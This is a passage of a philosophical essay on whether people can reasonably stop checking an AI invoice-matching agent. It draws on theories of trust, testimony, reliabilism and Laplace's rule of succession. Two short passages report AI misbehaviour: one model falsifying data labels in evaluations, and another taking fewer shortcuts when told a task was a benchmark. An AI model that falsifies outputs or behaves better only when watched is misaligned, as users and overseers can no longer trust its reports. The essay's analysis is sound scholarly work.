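A person can have considerable doubts and still hold this attitude. Nguyen imagines trusting a friend about films and then finding good reason to think the friend has got one cast list wrong. He would question that claim and go on accepting the others. He also imagines Esi, a psychologist who studies how unreliable memory is and readily admits that hers is unreliable too. She still trusts her memory if she acts without question on what it tells her about the time of a doctor's appointment. By the same reasoning,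 the bookkeeper could read about AI failures every evening and still trust her agent, as long as her worries never led her to question a particular batch.

Nguyen also distinguishes distrust from the absence of trust, as Katherine Hawley had said theories of trust should. To distrust something is to have an actively questioning attitude toward it. A person is neutral if she isn't asking questions but would if something prompted her to. Nguyen trusts pavements, distrusts ice, and is neutral about ordinary hiking paths, which he walks without worrying until he reaches a rough patch. Someone who skips a check therefore doesn't necessarily trust in his sense. If an odd-looking total would prompt her to check, she is only neutral.

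Kearns objects that the formula covers too much. A despot might announce, for example, that he will invade a neighbouring country. His aide, who despises him and dreads the invasion, accepts at once that it will happen and is too frightened to question this even privately. The formula seems to imply that the aide trusts the despot to invade. Kearns therefore adds that the person who trusts must treat the action as a means to some end of their own. Nguyen could reply that he describes trust as a way of relying on something, and that the aide is not relying on the invasion. The bookkeeper counts as trusting on either view, since she wants the invoices matched.

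The aide's fear is harder to deal with. If a manager punished anyone who doubted the agent, an employee who wanted correct batches might still learn never to question them. She would seem to trust the agent under both accounts, although many people would say she was only avoiding punishment.

### Where trust and belief part

Nguyen distinguishes trust from the basis on which someone came to trust. A climber may decide to trust a rope because it has held her many times. That record is her basis, and her trust is that she no longer questions the rope. Other people trust without any basis they could name, as Nguyen's small son did when he ate whatever his father handed him.

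Someone can believe that a thing is reliable and still not trust it. A novice climber has usually read that modern ropes don't break in normal use, and has chosen a careful partner to hold the other end. Halfway up the wall, her life depends on both, and she can't stop worrying about them. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has the novice climb slightly above her last anchor point and jump off repeatedly until falling bores her, then do the same from a little higher. In the Prindle Institute interview *A Different Way of Thinking about Trust with C. Thi Nguyen*, Nguyen says this takes hundreds or thousands of falls. By the end, she can give all her attention to the climb.

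The later falls can't have taught the climber much, since she already knew the rope would hold, but they changed how much attention she paid to it. Holton used the trust fall, in which people drop backwards into a partner's arms, to argue that we can decide to trust beyond our evidence. Nguyen replies that people do trust falls because they don't yet trust each other. They can decide to start practising, but unquestioning trust comes later, if at all.

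A person can also lose trust in others while still believing they are reliable. Another driver once lost control on a narrow country highway and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Afterwards, he says, he would have judged the average driver to be as considerate and responsive as before, and he relied on other drivers just as much. But he could no longer stop questioning whether they were reliable, and he drove in constant suspicion. This is one man's recollection, and the crash may have changed his estimate of the danger more than he realised. Still, the experience is familiar enough that the example does not depend entirely on his memory.

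People also trust things they have formed no opinion about. In the New Statesman's *How much should we trust technology?* (2021), Nguyen writes that before the crash he trusted brakes, steering cables and traffic lights a thousand times a day without realizing it. Esi even trusts her memory despite having a low opinion of memory in general.

A climber who read about her ropes before she got used to them can distinguish the evidence that they are safe from her own ease in using them. A bookkeeper who checks an AI agent's work gets both from the same batches, because each batch she matches tests the agent and also makes her more used to it. She has no obvious way to find out how much of her calm comes from what she learned and how much comes from boredom.

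### Letting the tool in

Nguyen thinks this kind of trust lets people make outside things part of their own agency, meaning how they think and act. He compares it to the way people rely on their own faculties. Someone who remembers a five o'clock appointment normally goes to it without first questioning her memory. Many people now rely on their phone calendars in the same way. Nguyen and his wife keep a shared shopping list online, and whichever of them is at the shop buys what is on it. He told the Prindle Institute that he once distrusted the software that stores the list, but has used it so much that he now trusts it more than his own memory.

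Nguyen uses this idea to answer Baier's claim that objects can disappoint us but cannot betray us. People speak of being betrayed by their hands or their memory, although neither has promised them anything. He suggests that this feeling is a kind of alienation that arises when something people had taken for part of themselves stops working as it should. That would explain why a collapsing bookshelf is merely annoying, while a car whose steering fails provokes a stronger reaction. It is harder to explain why an alarm clock can only disappoint, since it seems to be about as much a part of someone's morning as a phone calendar is.

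The same openness makes this trust dangerous, because a person who accepts whatever a source delivers also acts on its mistakes. Nguyen borrows a comparison from Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents. Units in some organisations interpret and question what they receive from each other, while units in other organisations act on it directly. The second arrangement is efficient, but it fails badly because one fault can spread through the whole system before anyone stops it.

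Software poses another problem that ropes don't, because the company that makes it can change it without users noticing. People who let Google Search direct their attention have handed part of their thinking to a process that Google keeps adjusting and that depends on components from many other sources. The bookkeeper got used to the agent as it was last spring. If the vendor has since replaced the underlying model, her trust has carried over to a system she has no experience with.

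Technology can also shape what its users want. In the New Statesman, Nguyen gives the example of someone who sets out to get fit and ends up caring about whatever her fitness tracker measures. Similarly, if the agent treats an invoice price difference of up to 2% as a match, the bookkeeper may come to see such differences as acceptable without having set that limit.

Nguyen calls people technologically gullible if they adopt each new device without considering what they are letting in. He does not advise them to question everything, because that would exhaust them and they would get very little done. He compares trusting a technology to opening a border with another country, which gives both sides great freedom but exposes each to the other.

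### The saving of attention

In a 1968 book, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann explained trust by the limits of human attention. He argued that the future holds far more possibilities than anyone can prepare for, and that a person who tried to consider them all could not even get out of bed. Someone who trusts acts as though some of these possibilities will not happen, even though they still could, and so has less complexity to deal with. A bookkeeper who trusts an AI agent to pay invoices can plan her day without thinking about forged ones, although the agent may still pay one.

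Luhmann argues that trust always goes beyond the information behind it. Past experience gives a person a starting point but never guarantees the outcome, so trusting means taking a risk. He adds that distrust, like trust, simplifies life. A bookkeeper who treated every batch of entries as suspect would know exactly what to do each morning, but the checking would take most of her day.

In a 1988 essay, Luhmann distinguishes trust from confidence. People who leave the house each morning without a weapon are usually confident, because it doesn't occur to them to carry one. Trust, in his sense, requires making a choice while knowing that it may turn out badly. By this definition, the bookkeeper trusted the agent when she first let a batch through unchecked, and her trust has since become confidence. Nguyen would say nearly the reverse, that she began to trust the agent only when it stopped occurring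 to her to check.

They disagree mainly about a word, but Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence has practical consequences. He observes that people may regret their own choice when trust goes wrong, but look for a cause outside themselves when confidence does. If the agent pays a forged invoice, the bookkeeper may sincerely believe the vendor is entirely at fault, because she no longer remembers taking a risk.

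Buechner, in *Trust and Ecological Rationality in a Computing Context*, defines moral trust so that it must save resources. This is a stronger claim than Luhmann needs. Parents may lie awake all night after lending a teenager the car, and it would be odd to deny that they trusted the teenager just because doing so saved them no effort.

### Trust from the surroundings

Much everyday trust doesn't come from people's own experience of whom or what they trust. In *Moral Repair* (2006), the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker describes what she calls default trust, an unreflective background to ordinary life in places and situations where people know what is normal and what is out of place. According to a passage quoted in *Trust in Future IT Environments*, people feel relatively safe in their own communities because they know "what to expect and whom to trust", not because they think nothing can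 harm them there.

*A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust* (2020) illustrates such a zone of default trust with a city subway. Passengers trust each other to leave enough room on the platform, although they have never met or checked each other's records. Walker also describes a diffuse form of default trust, directed at an organisation. Someone whose airline cancels her flight may resent the airline without resenting any pilot or clerk, because she was relying on the way people's work was organised, not on particular individuals.

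Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani extended these ideas to artificial agents. In their model, A trusts B when five conditions hold. A has a normative expectation that B will do something, meaning that A expects it *of* B and does not merely predict it. B is responsible for doing it. A is disposed to expect that B will do it responsibly. A could turn out to be wrong. The fifth condition is that, once the other four hold, A develops a disposition to trust B. *A Revision*, discussing people's trust in their own future selves, explains that without this disposition they would have to establish repeatedly that the other conditions still held. The disposition serves the same purpose when people trust anything they use every day.

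The second condition is hard to apply to software. *A Revision* considers the objection that nobody has normative expectations of dough. Bakers predict that it will rise, and would be confused if they resented it for staying flat. The paper replies that the setting matters. In a zone such as online banking, people have normative expectations of whoever or whatever fills a given role, and an artificial agent can fill one. This seems right about how customers talk. But when a transfer goes missing, it is hard to tell whether they resent the software or the bank. Walker's diffuse trust would explain resentment of the bank without making the software responsible for anything.

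Default trust can explain how trust starts even if that question remains unsettled. It requires only that people in some setting treat the agent's work as normal. A newcomer can then trust the agent on his first day, before he has seen it get a batch right.

### An objection to the whole picture

*Habit, Artificial Intelligence and the Ontological Performance of Trust* (2023), an article in a performing arts journal, rejects the assumption made so far that habit happens to a person who already exists. It reports that many authors treat predictable routine as a way to raise people's trust in AI. It cites the sociologist Barbara Misztal, who holds that habits help people manage the complexity of life. It also cites studies in which people with more experience of AI systems had more trust in automated decisions. This correlation can't show by itself that routine produces trust, because people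 who already trust these systems probably use them more.

The article's own objection draws on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who developed his view of habit partly from Hume. For Deleuze, habit gathers separate impressions into expectations, and the self consists of many such habits, including the habit of saying "I". On this view, those who recommend routine start too late, because they imagine an already formed user judging whether to trust an AI system, when earlier habits produced both the user and the judgement. The article argues that trust begins in feelings below the level of conscious thought, which a voice, an accent or a brand can arouse. It cites a research review by Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley, which reports that people usually trust expressive robots that make mistakes more than flawless robots that don't communicate.

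The article also argues that habit does more than tie people to what they know. Deleuze thought that repetition produces something new, so the article describes trust as a creative act that is open to an unknown future. It favors asking what new ways of thinking and relating an AI system makes possible over judging whether the system is good or bad.

The robot findings are good evidence that feelings affect trust, but one can accept them without believing that habits come before persons. They are also a reason for caution, since the vendor could give the agent a warmer manner without making it more accurate. The bookkeeper does have to judge whether to release a payment or hold it back, and for that she needs to know whether her trust is well placed. The idea of trust as creative openness gives her little help with this.

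### From checking to not asking

Experiments would be needed to find out whether real users lose the habit of checking, and how fast. But the different kinds of habit could easily combine in the bookkeeper's case.

In the first month, she matches every batch and finds nothing wrong. She quickly grows more confident that the next batch will be right, and more inclined to see the matching as a waste of time. At the end of the month she is behind with her work and lets one batch through unchecked. She knows she is taking a chance, and thinks about it on the way home. No supplier complains, and she thinks about it less the next time she skips the check.

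When she matched a batch, she found out that the agent had got it right, but when she skips one and hears nothing, she finds out only that nobody has complained. A supplier who is paid twice may not report it. The two kinds of batch feel much the same to her afterwards, so she is unlikely to notice the difference. If Hume is right about custom, both will strengthen her expectation, and her confidence can keep growing even after she has almost stopped collecting evidence.

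For some weeks she is in Nguyen's neutral state. She skips most batches, but an unfamiliar supplier or a strange total still makes her open the file. Meanwhile she gets used to pressing the button as soon as the notice appears. One day the list includes an unfamiliar supplier, and she releases the payment before she finishes reading the name. She could go back and look, but she decides that it is probably fine, as it always has been. In time she stops considering whether to look. If asked, she might say that she checks the agent now and then, because she remembers doing it.

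In the autumn, the firm hires a second clerk. The bookkeeper shows him the notice and the button, and he sees that nobody opens the files. Within a day he trusts the agent as much as she does, although he has never matched a batch or taken a risk on one. His comfort with it reassures her, even though he learned it from her.

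## Whether trust can be justified before it is checked

The second clerk has never checked the invoice agent's work. Philosophers have argued about people in his position since the eighteenth century, usually in debates about testimony, which cover every case of believing something because someone said it. The agent's notice that a batch is correct may not be testimony in the full sense, since it is unclear whether software can tell anyone anything, but the clerk treats it much as he would a note from a colleague.

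### The demand for evidence

Hume traced people's expectations to custom, but he also had a view about how much they should believe. A wise man, he wrote, "proportions his belief to the evidence", and he made no exception for what other people say. We believe witnesses, he thought, only because we have found that their reports usually fit the facts. His argument comes to this:

1. People should believe a claim only as firmly as their evidence supports it.
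2. Someone's word is evidence for a claim only if there is reason to think that person reliable.
3. That reason can't come from the person's own word, so it must come from observation.
4. Therefore people should believe what others tell them only as firmly as observation supports the speaker's reliability.

Philosophers call this conclusion reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to trust in one's own perception, memory and reasoning. It starts from a principle called evidentialism.

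In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship. He dismisses them by recalling its many safe voyages and sends it to sea full of emigrants, and it sinks. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to be confident on the evidence he had. The past voyages were some evidence that the ship was safe, but the owner's mistake was to use them to dismiss new doubts about its present condition when he could have had it inspected.

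In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady criticized Hume's argument. Hardly anyone has checked more than a tiny share of the reports they believe against the facts. Most people, for example, have never checked where they were born. If Hume instead meant everyone's pooled experience, his argument is circular, because each person knows about that experience mainly from testimony.

Elizabeth Fricker's 1994 essay "Against Gullibility" defends a local reductionism. A hearer needs grounds for thinking that this speaker is sincere and competent about this subject on this occasion, but she need not show that testimony in general is reliable. Fricker denies that hearers have a right to presume sincerity and competence without evidence, but she doesn't ask for an investigation each time. The hearer has to monitor the speaker for signs of lying or confusion, and she can do much of this without noticing,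 as when a slight hesitation makes her doubt an answer.

Such monitoring takes almost no effort with a colleague, but there is much less to monitor with the agent. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that AI systems lack the marks by which people detect a failing expert, such as hesitation and self-doubt. This is a little too strong for the invoice agent, which does set some invoices aside for the bookkeeper. But the clerk is again relying on the system's own report, and no such warning appears on the invoices it has wrongly passed. The clerk would have to open some files to monitor the agent in anything like Fricker's sense.

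He has some indirect evidence, since the firm still uses the agent and the bookkeeper seems content with it. A reductionist can let him count this, but only as weak evidence, because her contentment comes partly from batches she never checked, and the vendor may have replaced the version she did check.

### Trust as the default

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought that trust in testimony comes before experience, not from it as Hume held. In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he described two natural tendencies that fit each other. People tend to tell the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and to believe what others tell them, which he called the principle of credulity. He argued that if belief in testimony came from experience, it would be weakest in small children, but it is strongest in them and weakens as they encounter lies.

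Reid's observation suggests an argument for default trust:

1. People learn most of what they know by believing others, starting at an age when they can't assess anyone.
2. If they first needed evidence that their sources were reliable, they would know almost nothing.
3. They know a great deal.
4. Therefore they may believe what others tell them without such evidence, unless they have a reason not to.

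Fricker replies that a child's needs are a poor guide to what an adult may do, because an adult has learned how people and their reports work. This reasoning applies oddly to AI, because most adults know as little about how a software agent goes wrong as a child knows about liars, although the clerk, unlike the child, has another way to find out.

The most influential modern defence of trusting by default is Tyler Burge's 1993 paper "Content Preservation". Its Acceptance Principle, as Graham (2016) describes it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, entitles a person to accept any intelligible claim that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Burge distinguishes this entitlement from justification. A person can be entitled to a belief without being able to cite reasons for it, or even having the concept of a reason, according to *Cognition through Understanding*,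 a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Burge also tried to explain why the default holds. According to Anna-Sara Malmgren's *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), he holds that a hearer is entitled to rely both on her own understanding of a message and on the rationality of its source. Burge argues that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that reason aims at truth. On his view, a lie may serve the liar but sets one part of the liar's reason against another, so a hearer may disregard the possibility of a lie until something suggests it.

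Graham accepts default trust in people's reports but argues that Burge fails to derive it from the nature of reason. That leaves open whether it rests on contingent facts about human social life. An AI system that reasons might earn the same trust if people's reports are reliable because reason is. But if they are reliable because people live together, remember who lied and need each other's help, an AI system needs something to replace those circumstances.

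Burge extended the default to machines in a 1998 paper on computer proof, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* notes. In the best-known example of such a proof, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any flat map. They had a computer work through well over a thousand cases, too many for a mathematician to confirm by hand. Burge argued that people may be entitled to accept such results without first proving the computer reliable, because an intelligible output still points to a rational source, even if that source is the people who designed the machine.

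Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, reports that by 2011 Burge no longer thought testimony could ever justify a belief a priori, that is, without help from experience. But Burge still did not require hearers to establish the source's reliability first. Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, set a stricter standard for scientific simulations. They want trust to rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory.

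A program that checks a proof follows rules that people wrote and can inspect. Nobody wrote such rules for the language model behind the invoice agent. Developers trained it to produce text like what people write, and then to give answers that people or automatic graders rated highly. Intelligible output is a direct goal of this training. A person who writes a clear note about an invoice has probably looked at it, but a language model could write an equally clear note without having matched anything. Intelligibility is therefore a weaker sign of reliability when the source is a language model.

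Default trust in people also depends on their sincerity. A thermometer can't mislead anyone on purpose, so its users don't need to ask whether it is sincere. But GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in a few runs of Apollo's tests, so users can't ignore the question with an AI agent, whether or not they think it has purposes.

A colleague who lies about an invoice harms his own employer and risks his job and reputation, but the agent has neither to lose. The vendor can lose customers over the agent's errors, but this threat disciplines it only if some customers find them. Until then, the vendor profits as long as the agent seems accurate. If every office trusted the agent by default, as this one does, errors would come to light late. That would weaken the vendor's incentive to prevent them, which is one of the things that made default trust reasonable.

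Burge's theory allows for justified trust in an unreliable source. On Graham's reading, an entitlement requires reliability in normal conditions, which for language are roughly the conditions in which people acquired the ability to understand one another. A hearer who has left those conditions without noticing, perhaps because she has met a habitual liar, keeps her entitlement as long as she has no reason for doubt. The clerk's position is different because he knows he is reading a machine's output. A defender of the default could answer that this is no reason for doubt, because AI systems are now so familiar and so often right. But that answer relies on their track record, which is the kind of evidence Hume asked for.

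The default also lasts only until there is reason for doubt, so it protects people only if they can learn of such reasons. Most of the clerk's reasons for doubt would be in files he doesn't open.

### What has to stay fixed

Another argument for trusting without evidence starts from the regress of checks:

1. Every check relies, in the end, on something unchecked.
2. So if it were always unreasonable to rely on unchecked things, no check would be reasonable.
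3. Some checks are reasonable.
4. Therefore it is sometimes reasonable to rely on something unchecked.

This argument seems sound, but it shows only that something may go unchecked, not that the agent may. A tax office that can't audit every return must leave some unaudited, but no taxpayer can conclude from this that it should leave out his. The clerk still needs an account of which things may go unchecked.

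Ludwig Wittgenstein offers the beginnings of one in *On Certainty*, notes from the last eighteen months of his life. Someone carrying out an experiment may doubt many things, but not the existence of the apparatus in front of her. Doubts and questions depend on certainties like this one: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." He denies that people rely on these certainties because they lack the time to investigate everything and have to make do with assumptions. His argument therefore gives the clerk little support, since the office stopped opening files to save time.

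The accuracy of a batch is also not a hinge in Wittgenstein's sense, because anyone can doubt it and settle the doubt by opening the file. The person checking takes for granted that she can read and that the delivery notes haven't changed on their own overnight.

Hinges can also change, which Wittgenstein compared to the slow shifting of a river bed. One of his examples was the certainty that nobody had ever been on the moon, which became false in 1969. An office could come to treat its agent's accuracy as a hinge, so that whenever the agent and a delivery note disagreed, everyone suspected the note. But the office's certainty would give nobody a reason to think the agent was accurate.

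Crispin Wright's 2004 paper "Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?" turned Wittgenstein's idea into explicit conditions. Wright calls something a presupposition of an inquiry if anyone who doubted it beforehand would have to doubt that the inquiry was worth carrying out. A person is entitled to trust a presupposition without evidence if she has no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

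Suppose the clerk wants to find out from the agent's notice which invoices to pay. He then presupposes that the agent is accurate, because the notice would be useless to him if he doubted the agent's accuracy. But a man who consults a pendulum also presupposes that it works, so the requirement about further presuppositions has to separate the good cases from the bad. The clerk's case fails that requirement, because he could test the agent against the delivery notes, and his trust in his eyesight and the notes is more secure than his trust in the software. He therefore has no entitlement of Wright's kind to assume that the agent matches invoices correctly.

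Hidden dispositions come closer to meeting Wright's conditions, because investigators who want to find out whether the agent mishandles some rare kind of invoice may have to rely on other AI models that are no more secure than the agent. Even if the clerk had an entitlement, Carrie Jenkins and other critics object that Wright supplies a reason for getting on with an inquiry, which is different from a reason to think its presuppositions true. Wright himself discusses a related worry, that the risk in an unsupported assumption spreads to everything that depends on it. If the clerk merely assumes that the agent has no dangerous disposition, the conclusions he draws from its notices are no safer than that assumption.

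### Reliability that the user cannot see

Suppose the agent is excellent, but the clerk has no evidence about it. Externalists hold that facts a person knows nothing about can justify her beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* gives as one reason for this view that small children and animals seem to know things, although they can't reflect on how they know them.

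Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply externalism to computer simulations, whose steps are often too numerous for any person to follow or check. They call their view computational reliabilism. Its central argument is short:

1. A belief is justified if it results from a process that usually yields true beliefs.
2. A computer process can usually yield true beliefs even if nobody can follow its steps.
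3. Therefore people can have justified beliefs that result from a computer process nobody can follow.

Alvin Goldman introduced the idea that reliable processes justify beliefs, and he compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

Durán and Formanek then ask what entitles anyone to call a simulation reliable, and give four sources:

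- Verification and validation. Verification asks whether the program correctly computes the model its makers had in mind. Validation asks whether the results fit the world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers see whether different models agree. One team compared two epidemic simulations, one that represented individual Italians and one that divided the population into cells on a map.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Methods that work tend to survive, and programmers learn from the ones that fail.
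- Expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider this weak by itself, because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and groups these indicators under three headings: technical performance, scientific practice, and the debates in which communities accept or reject an algorithm. He also insists that accuracy isn't enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe its classifications, because criminality depends on laws and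 social circumstances, not on facial features such as the curve of a mouth.

His verdict is surely right, but it fits awkwardly with his definition. He calls an algorithm reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, and this one apparently did on the photographs it was given. He would answer that reliability is a tendency to get things right over an appropriate range of cases, and that a good score on one collection of photographs is poor evidence of it. This is fair, but it means that we must rely mostly on the indicators to judge whether an algorithm is reliable.

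The range matters for ordinary software too. Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It reportedly did well in the United States, though others have called many of the claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

Computational reliabilism faces a harder question about people like the clerk. Suppose he has a counterpart in another firm, who gets the same daily notices and leaves the same files unopened. The clerk's agent is excellent, but his counterpart's makes mistakes with credit notes. On this view the clerk's beliefs are justified and his counterpart's are not, although neither man could tell whether he has the better agent. Laurence BonJour made a similar objection in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman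 finds himself believing that the President is in New York. He is right, but it seems irrational for him to accept the belief.

Externalists reply that if people had to show that every process behind their beliefs was reliable, the regress would start again. This may show that the clerk's belief is justified, but it doesn't help him decide whether to open the file. Durán and Formanek partly concede the point by letting people rely on a computer process without first justifying it, but they require a researcher who cites a verification procedure in its favour to give reasons for thinking the procedure reliable. They acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

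Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, raise two further problems. First, people rarely have all the indicators for a system, so they may give too much weight to the few they have. Durán and Pozzi call this the "tyranny of the few". The clerk, for example, might know only the accuracy figure in the vendor's brochure. Second, rare failures can be grave. A diagnostic system that usually agrees with oncologists still counts as reliable if it tells one cancer patient that he is healthy, but it is unclear whether his doctors may go on relying on it as before.

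A recent restatement, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), claims less. On its definition, a reliable process gives a person defeasible reasons (ones that later evidence can overturn) to treat its outputs as admissible inputs to action and further deliberation. The clerk may then take the notice into account when he decides what to pay, without treating the matter as closed.

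### Deferring to a better judge

Sometimes the clerk will have an opinion of his own about an invoice, and it will differ from the agent's. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that a better judge's verdict should replace a person's own reasons instead of joining them. Such a verdict is a preemptive reason, an idea she adapts from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Lange sets out how the argument for it would apply to AI:

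1. The system gets more answers right in some field than the user does.
2. So when they disagree, the system is more likely to be right.
3. A user who sometimes follows her own opinion against the system will therefore get fewer answers right than one who never does.
4. Therefore she should let the system's answer replace her own reasons.

As an invented example, suppose an agent and a clerk each judge whether 1,000 invoices match. The agent judges 98% of them correctly, the clerk judges 90% correctly at a quick glance, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will disagree about 116 invoices, and the agent will be right about 98 of those. If the clerk always follows the agent, he gets 980 invoices right. If he follows his own opinion in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, he gets 940 right.

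But the clerk needn't choose at random. If he took a phone call in which the supplier cancelled the order, he knows something the agent doesn't, and his opinion about that invoice is probably better. The numbers also show only which conclusion he should usually reach. A clerk who weighed the agent's opinion properly against his own would also side with the agent in ordinary disagreements, without disregarding his own reasons.

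Arnon Keren connects preemption with trust itself. He holds that trusting someone partly means acting on a reason not to take precautions against being let down, and checking is one such precaution. This describes friendship well, but it is less clear where an office would get such a reason when it uses software. If the reason is that the software is reliable, someone must already have found out that it is.

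Lange rejects preemption for AI because users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know, and a doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis may drop her own reasoning and get none in return. He proposes that users treat a system's output as one reason among others. They should defer to a recognised AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference when the question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when they have reasons of their own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

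These warnings are sensible, but the rule is closer to preemption than Lange suggests. Under it, the user either defers or holds back, so a clerk who sees none of the warning signs defers, much as Zagzebski would advise. Some of the signs are also hard for him to see. He doesn't know which kinds of invoice the vendor validated the agent on, and he would discover recurring errors only by checking.

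Lange concludes that few current systems will easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when they should stop deferring to it. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close. Deferring to such a system can excuse the clerk from repeating checks, but only if someone else has already made them.

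### Trusting someone to make them trustworthy

A shopkeeper learns that the man he has just hired has a conviction for petty theft. In Richard Holton's example, he can decide to leave the man in charge of the till anyway, without believing that he is honest. He may think that trust is the best way to bring the man back among honest people. His reasoning needs no evidence of honesty:

1. Some people become more trustworthy when others trust them.
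2. That result can be worth the risk of a loss.
3. Therefore it can be reasonable to trust someone before there is evidence that he is trustworthy.

Victoria McGeer's "Trust, Hope and Empowerment" (2008) proposes that such trust might work by giving the trusted person a hopeful picture of what they could be, which they may then try to live up to. Philip Pettit had earlier suggested a less high-minded mechanism. People like others to think well of them, and those who are trusted learn that someone does, but they can keep that good opinion only by behaving well.

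On either explanation, the shopkeeper has practical reasons to leave the man with the till. Doing so may in time help to make him honest, but these reasons are not evidence that he is honest today. If money goes missing, the shopkeeper's hopes for the man don't show that he didn't take it.

The clerk's trust would work in this way only if the agent did better work because he depends on it, and kept doing so. Peralice tentatively found that Claude Fable 5.2 took fewer shortcuts when told in the prompt that the task was a benchmark, which suggests a response to examination, not to trust. If a model does better work when it expects an examiner, telling it that nobody will check could make its work worse.

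Trust might also affect the agent through training. Suppose the vendor records every released batch as a success and trains later versions on those records. The office's trust would then push the agent towards whatever the office lets through, including errors that nobody looked for. This differs from the case of the man at the till, who knows what honesty requires of him, because the training records contain only what the office approved.

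The vendor's engineers are people, so they could respond as McGeer describes. An engineer might take more care over the next update if she knew that a small firm relied on the agent's output to pay its suppliers. But she wouldn't learn this from a clerk who silently presses a button.

### Three questions about an unopened file

It helps to judge the clerk's habit, his belief and his act separately. A habit covers many cases, so it can be reasonable to form one even if it sometimes goes wrong, provided it suits those cases and something would interrupt it when they change. Even if the agent is good, the clerk's habit has a weakness, because he copied it from the bookkeeper and would have copied it just as quickly if the agent had been poor.

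Whether he is justified in believing that today's batch is correct is a separate question. Hume and Fricker would ask what evidence he has, Burge whether he has any reason for doubt, and Durán whether the agent is reliable, so they may disagree about the same batch. None of them would accept being busy as a reason for the belief. Even philosophers who think a person needs more evidence when more is at stake don't think that a shortage of time makes a batch more likely to be correct.

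Before releasing a payment, he also has to consider the sum and the effort of checking. He might sensibly pay a bill for 40 euros with little reason to believe the agent. If the bill is for 400,000 euros and the supplier has just changed banks, he would be foolish not to telephone, even if he were 99% sure that the agent was right. A 1% chance of losing the whole sum costs 4,000 euros on average, while the call takes a few minutes and doesn't require him to give up his belief or his habit.

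## What a record of good behaviour does and does not show

The bookkeeper can offer a better defence of her habit than lack of time. Suppose she matched 100 batches against the original documents before she stopped checking, and all 100 were correct. Her confidence grew with each correct batch, so her habit was based on experience. The strength of this defence depends on how much she can learn from 100 correct batches.

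### The next batch and the next hundred

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how strongly a run of successes should make someone expect another. His rule of succession assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of success, and that the cases are otherwise independent. It also assumes that the observer starts out treating every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the probability that the next case succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For 100 good batches out of 100, this is 101/102, or about 99%.

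To find the probability that the next 100 batches are all good, she multiplies the probabilities for each in turn: 101/102 × 102/103 × … × 200/201. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 101/201, just over half. On average, she should expect about one bad batch in the hundred.

If she lets a single batch through unchecked, the only figure that matters is the 99% chance that it is correct. But if she makes a habit of not checking, she is relying on the next hundred batches as well, and the record gives roughly even odds that all of them are correct.

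Laplace's assumption of ignorance gives zero probability to the chance of success being exactly 1, so no record, however long, can make it at all probable that the agent never errs. A colleague might instead start with a probability of one half that the agent never errs, and spread the other half evenly over all success rates. After the same 100 batches, he should be 101/102 sure that the agent never errs. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and they can't tell from the batches which starting point was right.

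When Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise, he added that anyone who understands why the sun rises has far better grounds for expecting it than a count of past sunrises. The bookkeeper does not have that kind of understanding of why her agent behaves as it does.

### What a clean record rules out

Statisticians can avoid choosing a starting point by asking which failure rates would make the record unlikely. If an agent gets each case wrong with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* correct cases in a row is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a failure rate of 1%, 300 correct cases would happen only about 4.9% of the time. So 300 cases without a failure put the failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular agent fails less than 1% of the time.

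A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/*n*. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact requirements: 29 clean trials for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. The bookkeeper's 100 batches give a limit of about 3%, which means an office that handles 1,000 batches a year could have up to about 30 bad ones.

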